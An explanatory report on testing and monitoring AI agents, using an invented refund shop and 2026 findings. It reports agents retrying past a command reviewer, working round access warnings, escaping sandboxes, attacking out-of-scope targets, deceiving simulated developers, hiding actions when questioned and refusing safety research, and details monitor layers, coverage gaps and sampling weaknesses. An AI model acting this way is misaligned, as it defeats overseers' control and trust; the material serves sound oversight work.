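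τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the 26 tasks that passed this check, and compared the results with those on the full set. Without the faulty tasks, success rates rose significantly, and predictability and safety improved for almost every agent. A wrong answer key lowers the predictability score because an agent that solves a task and says so confidently looks overconfident when it is marked wrong. Consistency and robustness showed no such general improvement. A wrong answer key need not affect outcome consistency, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times and is marked wrong each time still gets full marks for consistency.

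Almost half the tasks in the full airline set were faulty, so in any comparison that used it, a difference of a few percentage points between two agents probably meant little.

### Two objections to measuring reliability

Most of these metrics would become redundant if agents were capable enough to succeed at everything. Such an agent would necessarily be perfectly consistent, lose nothing to faults or rewording, and have no failures to predict.

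Rabanser and colleagues reply that a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be reliable within its limits. Their results and the formula for outcome consistency both support this. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, and it returns to 0.64 only when the chance reaches 90%. A more capable agent can therefore be less consistent across a wide range of success rates. Safety is even less tied to capability, because an agent can finish a task by breaking a rule.

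An agent's remaining unreliability matters more when no one checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. They count customer-service chatbots among the systems whose output takes effect without human review.

The other objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Someone who asks an agent for ten advertising slogans wants them to differ. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for the route an agent takes. They recommend measuring the route's consistency where people need to audit or reproduce a process, and leaving it out of the average for open-ended creative work. This seems a sufficient answer for refunds. The shop doesn't want variation in whether customers get their money, but it can tolerate some in the order of harmless lookups, as long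 as the identity check comes first.

Neither reply shows that a reliable agent will behave well. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. Their tests also use ordinary variation and accidental faults, which give an agent little reason to misbehave.

### Tests of propensity

In a propensity test, the tester builds a realistic situation in which an unwanted act would help the agent finish its task, leaves it at least one acceptable alternative, and counts how often the agent commits the act. In the shop example, the refund tool could return an error while the agent still had access to the accounts department's payment system. If the agent used the payment system in 14 of 200 runs (invented figures), the rate would be 7%. Apologising and passing the case to staff would count as good behaviour,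 even though the customer would not have a refund by the end of the run.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several of these tests. In a simple one, the agent gets a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable, and a grader checks whether the final answer admits this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, a second model reviews the agent's risky commands and has just refused one. The agent can stop or find a safer way, but it fails if it retries nearly the same command or bypasses the reviewer through a gap in its configuration. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying, while GPT-6 Astra never failed.

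In the other test, the obstacle was a warning in the working environment, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. Even so, 19% is high for a model that never tried to get round the reviewer. Both tests concern respect for restrictions, but the agent's behaviour evidently depends on the kind of restriction.

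OpenAI built the reviewer and warning tests after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra, so the model could not have practised on them during training. A model that has practised on a test may have learned only the right answer to that test.

OpenAI chose many of the situations in these tests because they provoke bad behaviour, and revised one repeatedly for that purpose, so the rates do not estimate how often an agent misbehaves in ordinary use. For an estimate closer to ordinary work, OpenAI used the simulation of internal Codex tasks. It kept each past conversation unchanged up to the last turn, had both models produce a new final turn, and used another model to imitate the results of their tool calls. Among 54,218 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to (0.063%), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%).

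Testers can also count unwanted acts in tests designed for something else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reviewed its tests of hacking ability and counted the runs in which a model took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and every model AISI tested did so at least sometimes. The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards, so an agent's account of its own conduct is a poor substitute for the trajectory.

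### Automated audits

Writing realistic situations by hand is slow, and testers soon run out of ideas. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, uses language models for much of this work. A person describes in a few sentences what to investigate. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls, while the tested model responds as if the tools were real. The auditor can change its approach depending on what the tested model does. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it for several kinds of unwanted behaviour.

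For the shop, the auditor might be instructed to find out whether the agent will pay a refund to someone who has a moving story but cannot prove their identity. The auditor could claim a bereavement in one run, threaten legal action in another and present a forged-looking email from the shop's manager in a third. No money would move, because the auditor would only simulate the payment system. Engineers could run hundreds of these conversations in the time it takes a person to write a few, and they could read the worst transcripts themselves.

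AISI used Petri to examine whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. According to the website Nexairi Mentis, it found no confirmed sabotage in four frontier models, but two Claude models frequently refused to help with safety-relevant research tasks, giving reasons such as concern about the direction of the research. A count of sabotage alone would have missed these refusals, which are also a problem for researchers who need the work done.

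An audit of this kind is useful for exploring behaviour, but its percentages need careful interpretation. They depend on how persistent the auditor is, how accurate the judge is and whether the invented tool results are convincing enough that the model doesn't recognise a test. The percentages are best used to compare models within the same audit.

### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

Even that comparison can give opposite results in different tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a 2.4% rate of misaligned outcomes on the company's computer-use safety benchmark, down from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later the same month, AISI published a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the scope of its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI's index of publications states this finding without figures, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply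 chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

| | OpenAI's computer-use benchmark | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour | Hard security exercises in which earlier attempts have failed |
| What counts | A misaligned outcome | A completed attack on an out-of-scope target |
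| Protections | Command reviewer and confirmation policy switched off | Classifiers that block cyberattacks switched off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's system card describes what appears to be the same family of computer tasks. The agent works in applications for email, messaging, project management and sales, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, and every task has a safe route to completion. The possible bad outcomes include unauthorised payments and leaked data. For the published comparison OpenAI put all models, including Anthropic's, on the same generic scaffold. The best of the three Claude models it lists, Claude Fable 5.1, had a rate of 9.5%. With the command reviewer switched on, GPT-6 Astra's rate fell to 1.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 4.3%, so much of the difference between the two models disappears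 with a protection that Codex users normally have. (The system card gives 3.4% and 18.8% without a confirmation policy. The difference in scaffold may explain why these don't match the launch figures.)

In AISI's simulation, internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The agent attacked the supply chain by trying to get harmful code into software that other people rely on, and it deceived simulated developers along the way. Other models produced the results of the tool calls through a version of Petri, so nobody was harmed.

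GPT-6 Astra seemed reckless, yet it often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. If AISI had counted how often a model asks before acting, GPT-6 Astra would have scored best of the three.

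The wording of the task mattered even more. According to the system card, GPT-6 Astra carried out the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, and in two of 500 (0.4%) when they excluded it more explicitly. The 12% is well below the 29.2% that Help Net Security reported from AISI's later publication, and neither source explains the gap. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later figure may come from a revised test. The exact rate is uncertain, but in both accounts clear instructions made the attacks rare without eliminating them.

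Greater hacking skill may account for some of the increase over GPT-5.6 Sol, because a model must be capable of an attack to complete it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished on AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. But skill is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned activities short of a complete attack, such as creating fake identities. Reporting the number of attempts separately from completed attacks would help to distinguish willingness from ability.

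OpenAI's own tests also don't support explaining the two results by saying that GPT-6 Astra behaves well in offices and badly in security exercises. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target that was off limits. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. AISI's test was also a hard security exercise with a forbidden shortcut, but it ranked the models in the opposite order.

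OpenAI developed that test after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke out of a security evaluation and into another company's systems. The company says it did not train the model on planted targets of this kind, but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. This training may have carried over to the planted target but not to AISI's less familiar temptation. Or GPT-6 Astra may have attacked in AISI's simulation partly because it had noticed that nothing there was real. Neither explanation is established. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results.

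OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". Most of the tests in the system card support this, though OpenAI also published AISI's contrary findings there. But the claim summarises many tendencies, and whether it is true depends on how much weight each one is given. A plain average of the two rates in the table would be about 16% for GPT-6 Astra and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the models behave much alike, although they differ on both tests. The average also has no clear meaning, because the testers chose how tempting to make each situation, and other choices could have produced quite different rates.

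The same problem exists within a single benchmark. In the system card's workplace tests, GPT-6 Astra's overall rate of misaligned outcomes under the default confirmation policy was 3.0%. The rate was 0% in the tests for destructive action, 4.3% in those for unauthorised transactions and 4.5% in those for data leaks. In the simulation of ordinary Codex tasks, it received fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials such as passwords and access keys. For a shop that wants an agent to issue refunds, the transactions figure is the most relevant, but the shop would still need to repeat the test with its own refund tool and rules.

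## What does monitoring a deployed agent involve?

Even a test with the shop's own refund tool and rules covers only the situations that someone thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for very long periods misbehaved in ways that the company's tests before release had not revealed. The misbehaviour appeared during limited internal use, which OpenAI was monitoring.

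In one example, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to restrict its outside access, and then published its entry. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. A test that ended after half an hour would probably have recorded no breach.

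OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines belonging to its user and tried and failed to get into machines belonging to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention since. It gave no counts, and it could report only what its monitoring had detected.

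thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, objects that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is sitting on a time bomb. This is a good reason not to treat the repaired model as safe, since each patch deals with a failure that people have already noticed. It is a weaker objection to monitoring, because without it OpenAI would have had the same model and known less about it. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

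### Six kinds of monitoring

The six kinds of monitoring that Rao and colleagues distinguish cover much more than misconduct. For the invented shop, they could look like this:

| Kind | What it measures | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of valid refund requests that the agent completes |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives steady service | How often the refund tool times out |
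| Human factors | Whether people find the system clear and its output good | Whether customers understand why the agent refused them |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Attempts to get refunds on other people's orders |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines | Whether refunds meet consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people's wellbeing | Whether refusals fall more heavily on some groups |

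An unchecked refund could belong under functionality, security or compliance. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, and none of the categories is specifically for an agent's conduct. The list is more useful to the shop for finding gaps in its monitoring than for deciding where each event belongs.

The categories come from a review of 87 papers and from three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the papers by topic. Human factors came up more in the remarks, and security came up more in the papers. This is good evidence of what practitioners found difficult, but it does not show how common each difficulty is. The workshops also took place more than a year before the agent incidents of summer 2026.

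### One unchecked refund, from the log to a new test

Suppose that at 1.20 on a Tuesday afternoon a stranger contacts the shop with an order number from a discarded parcel label. He asks for the $85 price of some headphones as store credit, sent to a new email address. The agent looks up the order and issues the credit without an identity check. The figures for that day are also invented:

| Tuesday | Count |
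|---|---|
| Conversations | 400 |
| Refunds in the payment company's records | 70 |
| Refunds that appear in monitored trajectories | 68 |
| Refunds that a simple rule flags | 12 |
| Flagged refunds that a model judge confirms as unchecked | 5 |
| Unchecked refunds that went to the wrong person | 1 |

The shop can detect a missing identity check only if it logs the checks that take place. It therefore needs to log everything in a trajectory, however routine, along with the time of each entry and the versions of the model, instructions and scaffold in use. If the identity service lost one log entry in 35, the monitor would wrongly flag about two refunds a day as unchecked.

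These records start out in separate systems, with messages in the chat software, identity checks in the identity service and refunds at the payment company. The simplest way to join them into a trajectory is to give each conversation a number and attach it to every tool call. But a customer may pass the identity check, lose the connection and get the refund in a new conversation. Unless the shop links the two conversations, it will wrongly count the refund as a violation. If the agent hands part of the work to another agent, the shop also needs the second agent's records.

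Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor reviews. The shop cannot calculate it from the monitor's records, which leave out whatever the monitor missed. But the payment company lists 70 refunds, of which 68 appear in monitored trajectories, so coverage of refunds is 97%. The other two came through the telephone line, where the same agent runs on separate software that nobody had connected to the monitor. The shop could also correctly report coverage as 99.5% by counting conversations (398 out of 400), but it learns more about its money from the refund figure.

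The next step is a quick screen, so that the shop doesn't have to review every conversation carefully. Here it's enough to use a simple rule that flags any refund with no successful identity check before it. The rule flags the headphones refund and 11 others.

Most misconduct is harder to define. OpenAI has used models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Conversations with such signs were roughly twice as likely to contain problems. That screen would miss the headphones case, because the stranger got what he wanted and presumably left happy. Every screen misses some misconduct, so the shop should also review a random sample of the conversations its screen doesn't flag.

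A stronger model then reads the 12 flagged trajectories in full and compares them with the refund rules. In seven of them, the customer had logged in to an account before the chat began, which the shop accepts as proof of identity. The model confirms that the agent did not check identity in the other five. Because it reads only flagged trajectories, it can remove the screen's false alarms but cannot find cases the screen missed.

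A member of staff, or another agent with access to the logs, now has to find out why the agent skipped the check and how far the problem has spread. In its recorded reasoning for the headphones refund, the agent noted that the order lookup had returned the word "verified". The supplier of the lookup tool had added that field at one o'clock to show that a delivery address exists, but the agent took it as proof of the customer's identity. All five unchecked refunds came after this change. The four besides the headphones were requested by the real customers.

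How severe are these cases? Judged by the damage done, only the headphones matter. Judged by the damage that the act could have done, all five are equally severe, because the agent made the same mistake each time and was merely lucky in its customers. The shop should record both judgements. It would be wise to base the alert on the possible damage, since otherwise four lucky refunds would look like a reason to wait. (How many such cases should trigger a response is a question about thresholds.)

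The alert has to reach someone on duty with the authority to switch off the refund tool. It should include the trajectory, the amount, and whether the shop can still reverse the payment. At Rao and colleagues' workshops, some participants said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. The shop should settle this beforehand, because the credit may be spent while staff discuss whose job it is to cancel it.

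On this Tuesday, a member of staff opens the alert at 1.55. By 2.10 she has routed all refunds to staff and cancelled the credit, which the stranger has not yet spent. The four refunds to genuine customers took place during those 50 minutes, so a slower response would have let more refunds through unchecked. The engineers then restore the old version of the lookup tool, and the shop tells the owner of the headphones what happened.

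Some of an agent's actions can't be fully undone. OpenAI quickly closed its model's public contest entry, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. That disclosure did no harm and presumably helped the contest, but nobody could be sure of the same if an agent disclosed customers' addresses.

Finally, the engineers turn the case into a test. A simulated caller gives someone else's order number, the lookup returns "verified", and the agent passes only if it asks for proof of identity before paying. The engineers run the test 50 times with different wording, products and tool results, so that the agent doesn't just learn to ask for proof whenever it sees the word "verified". They restore the agent's refund tool only after these runs. OpenAI reports that models that improved on tests built from real incidents also behaved more safely in use,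 but it gives no figures.

Other companies can also use such cases if they hear about them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months.

### Reviewing a run afterwards, or checking an action first

The shop could have prevented the loss by building its rule into the refund tool, so that the tool blocked any payment without an identity check. This would cost almost nothing and cause no noticeable delay. It is clearly the best solution for rules that are simple and known in advance, provided the engineers write the check correctly. A check that looked for the word "verified" would have let the credit through.

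Rules that require judgement need a model to apply them, and then the choice is less obvious:

| | Review after the run | Check before an action |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | None for the customer, but people learn of the problem late | The agent waits for an answer before it acts |
| Cost | The reviewer reads each trajectory once | The reviewer reads the record so far before every checked action |
| Preventing harm | Can limit or reverse damage and prevent repeats | Can prevent the act itself |
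| A false alarm | Wastes a reviewer's time | Holds up a legitimate action |

The difference in cost grows quickly with the length of a run. If a run has n tool calls, a reviewer that reads it once at the end reads n calls. A reviewer that rereads everything before each call reads 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 calls. For a refund with three calls, the reviewer reads six calls instead of three, which hardly matters. For a coding agent that makes 1,000 calls, it reads 500,500 instead of 1,000. Software can store and reuse some of the work on the earlier text, which lowers the cost, but the agent still has to wait for each check. At five seconds a check, 1,000 checks would add about 83 minutes.

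Reading only the latest call takes much less compute, but it can miss misconduct spread across several innocent-looking steps, such as the split refund for the coffee machine. OpenAI found a similar weakness in safeguards that judge one action at a time. Its long-running model got round a block through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone, and it stated this purpose in its comments.

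OpenAI's monitor for that model reviews the trajectory during the run and can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This can stop a long run partway without delaying every action, though a user in a hurry may dismiss the warning. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce needless interruptions without weakening the monitor.

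For most businesses it makes sense to check only dangerous or hard-to-reverse actions beforehand and to review the rest afterwards. The shop's agent can look up orders without a prior check, but sending money to a new address should require one.

### OpenAI's monitoring in March 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from coding agents used by its own employees. Most of the rest came from custom or local setups. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of the company's most powerful models at the time and had access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its recorded reasoning. The system sent higher-severity cases to people for review within 30 minutes.

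According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were trying to provoke misconduct. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and more serious conduct such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently pursues hidden aims.

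This amounts to fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 trajectories, or about seven a day, which a small team could investigate properly. OpenAI found that its models were often too eager to get round restrictions to finish a user's task. It saw no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others they had not. This is reassuring, but employees report only what they notice, so both they and the monitor might miss an agent that hid its conduct well. Estimating how many cases were missed requires other methods. A monitor might also share the faults of the model it watches, or even deliberately fail to report its misconduct. OpenAI has several monitors review each trajectory, including some based on older models, which should reduce these risks but may not remove them.

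Later tests cast doubt on the 99.9% coverage figure. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested the system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), they found that about 10% of the coding traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found ways to delay or switch off monitoring, most of which OpenAI says it has fixed. The two coverage figures refer to different months and may use different definitions, so the earlier one may have been accurate. Still, it took outsiders to find the gap, and the shop would have a similar problem if it relied on its monitor to count refunds.

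The March system reviewed actions after the agent had taken them. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster version could eventually check actions beforehand.

### The layered system of October 2026

The Hugging Face incident in July exposed a larger gap in monitoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model, used only within OpenAI, that was running with reduced safeguards during security evaluations. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations, so better monitors would not have helped.

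In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company described a system that it had expanded considerably since then. The system has four layers:

| Layer | What reviews the agent | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes (small classifiers) | Look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewer model | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised acts and attempts to manipulate an evaluation |
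| 2 | An investigative agent | Reads the agent's full history, reconstructs events and can run code in an isolated environment |
| 3 | An automated investigation | For sensitive work, compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person |

As in the shop, the early stages use few resources and the later ones are more thorough. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes similar systems at two other developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These also start with probes and pass suspicious cases to a language model, but they look for misuse by people instead of misconduct by the model.

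OpenAI set its probes to catch as much as possible, accepting some false alarms. It also sends the reviewer model a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. If the probes always miss a certain kind of misconduct and it occurs in k runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 51% for 14 runs and 90% for 45. Random sampling is therefore useful for discovering recurring problems, but it has only a 5% chance of including a single disaster.

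OpenAI sends internal coding traffic and the training runs of the most advanced models directly to the reviewer, bypassing the probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart, which would help with agents whose turns last for hours. At the next layer, a security investigator looks for events that may require someone to intervene, such as a sandbox escape, and a separate alignment investigator looks for conduct worth studying.

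To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. If this is accurate, responders would have had plenty of time to act.

However, a replay by the system's builder is weak evidence about new cases. OpenAI expanded the monitoring knowing what had happened in July, so it would be surprising if the new version had missed it. Recorded agents also can't change their behaviour in response to a monitor, and catching one incident is little evidence that the monitor would catch misconduct that looks different. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that the company carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation.

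A case from September is better evidence because it was a live event. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been cut off. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. But this is one success, reported by OpenAI, and the misconduct was broadly the same kind as in July.

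Response times are also longer in some cases. Diario TI reported that by late October, alerts to responsible staff worked only during office hours, except during the training of the most advanced models, and were switched off for internal coding traffic. If the shop had office-hours alerts and the agent sent a credit to a stranger at 6.30 on a Friday evening, nobody would see the alert until 9.00 on Monday, 62½ hours later, however quickly the monitor flagged it.

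Outside checks may become more common. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access can include OpenAI's monitoring systems. Apollo will examine whether the safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

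Two days after the agreements, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company monitored its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. The company combines monitoring with sandboxes and other safeguards, and says the July incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It surely should not rely on monitors alone either, since they can miss problems or raise the alarm too late.

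### Logs, visibility, privacy and cost

A company with OpenAI's resources also has the advantage of running both the model and the software around it. Most businesses that deploy agents don't run both, and several of the obstacles Rao and colleagues collected are worse for them.

Scattered logs make monitoring harder. When a system runs across many computers, communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every part at the same moment. Even small timing errors matter if a rule depends on the order of events. Suppose a shop's agent checks a customer's identity six seconds before paying a refund, but the identity service's clock runs ten seconds fast. In the combined record, the check appears four seconds after the payment, so a rule requiring the check to come first flags the run even though the agent did nothing wrong.

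Rao and colleagues also found that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information. The developer of the shop's model may see the text that goes in and out without learning that a credit went to a stranger. The shop can learn this from the customer, but if it rents the model over the internet, it usually can't access the model's internal activity, which a probe would need. Workshop participants added that employees sometimes use AI services through personal accounts, in which case the employer may not know there is anything to monitor.

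Sharing logs would help, but refund conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details, as when a customer explains that she missed the deadline because she was in hospital. The law may forbid a company to share such records without consent, and contracts with business customers may forbid it too. Removing names isn't always enough, because times and other details can still identify someone. If the shop deleted the messages and kept only the tool calls, it would still know which refunds the agent paid, but not what the agent had promised.

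The last obstacle is cost, which participants considered a particular problem for long agent tasks. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the agents in the Hugging Face incident left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. METR's team, which investigated the incident, relied heavily on AI to read this material and spent roughly $400,000 on model use, or about $300 per transcript if the message board is ignored. A refund conversation is far shorter, so the shop's main expense would probably be staff time.

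Companies can save money by reviewing only a sample, but they then miss most rare events. According to Diario TI, Anthropic reviews 0.2% of some of its internal traffic, including the traffic in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. At that rate, misconduct would have to occur in about 350 separate runs before the sample was more likely than not to include at least one case.

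## What is normal behaviour for an agent, and how is a change detected?

A company may not be able to review every trajectory, but software can easily count the tool calls, retries of failed calls and handovers to staff in all of them. These counts rarely prove misconduct, but a change in them shows where to investigate. To recognise a change, the company needs a baseline, which is the range of the agent's measured behaviour in a reference period. Drift is a lasting change from that baseline, as opposed to a single afternoon of unusual behaviour.

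### Building a baseline

The invented shop could use eight ordinary weeks, without a big sale or a software update, as its reference period. These are its figures for private customers who ask about an existing order (all invented):

| Measure | Usual level | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-call mix | 60% order lookups, 25% identity checks, 15% refunds | The agent has begun to skip identity checks |
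| Run length | Median 4 tool calls, 99th percentile 15 | The agent goes round in circles on hard cases |
| Retries | 3% of tool calls | A tool is failing, or the agent keeps pushing against a refusal |
| Requests for clarification | 12% of conversations | The agent has started to guess |
| Handovers to staff | 4% of conversations | The agent copes better, or no longer asks for help |
| Human interruptions | 0.5% of conversations | Staff trust the agent less, or watch it more closely |

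Run length needs two figures because the median hardly changes when a few runs become very long. The tool-call mix misses calls to tools that aren't on its list. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a profile made only from counts of known tools records a run that uses none of them as a row of zeros. If the shop's agent started paying refunds through the accounts department's payment system, the mix would not include those payments. The shop should therefore count calls to unlisted tools separately.

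A baseline is useful only for a particular task and group of users. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and used a model to rate each user's expertise at the task. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's. The gap appeared within every kind of work, so a run length that is normal for an expert could be a warning sign for a novice. Baselines can also become outdated. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, so a baseline from October would have described a rather different mix of work from April's.

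Suppose that 4% of the shop's conversations with private customers end in a handover, compared with 12% for business customers, whose contracts are more complicated. If business customers go from 5% to 25% of all conversations, the overall handover rate rises from 4.4% to 6.0%, even though the agent treats each group exactly as before.

### How people use agents in practice

The largest published set of figures of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, through which other companies build agents on Anthropic's models, and on Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted.

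| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn, median | Claude Code | About 45 seconds |
| Length of a turn, 99.9th percentile | Claude Code | From under 25 minutes to over 45, October 2025 to January 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | Claude Code | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
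| Tool calls with some human involvement | API | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |
| Tool calls with a human apparently in the loop, all tasks | API | 73% |
| Tool calls that appeared irreversible | API | 0.8% |

Experienced users approve more actions automatically than new users, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic explains that new users check each action before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Either way, a rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has got worse.

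The 0.8% figure is low, but it still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample. It is also a share of calls, not of runs, so it can understate how many runs have irreversible effects. If a coding agent edits files 199 times and then sends one email to a customer, 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but the run has an irreversible effect. Work with long strings of edits also counts for more in a sample of calls, and software engineering made up nearly half of this one. The API figure would be a poor baseline for the shop, where the cracked-kettle refund took three calls, one of which moved money.

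Anthropic could not link separate API requests into sessions, so it saw each of these calls with only the context included in the request. In such data, the split refund for the coffee machine might look like two ordinary payments. Anthropic also could not tell whether an action was real. Many of the riskiest groups of calls seemed to be security tests, and a trading agent's trades might have been simulated.

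The more serious limitation is that Claude judged whether each call was risky, reversible or under human supervision, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data. They checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, although its customers may have review steps that it can't see. A small error rate would matter most for the 0.8% figure, because a few mislabelled calls per thousand could change it substantially.

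### When the measure moves but the model doesn't

It would be natural to read the near-doubling of the longest turns as a sign that the models had become more capable. Anthropic doubts that this is the whole explanation, because the increase was smooth across model releases, whereas better models should have produced a jump at each launch. Regular users may have come to trust the tool with longer and more ambitious jobs, and the product itself was improving. (The argument isn't conclusive, since people may need weeks to discover what a new model can do.)

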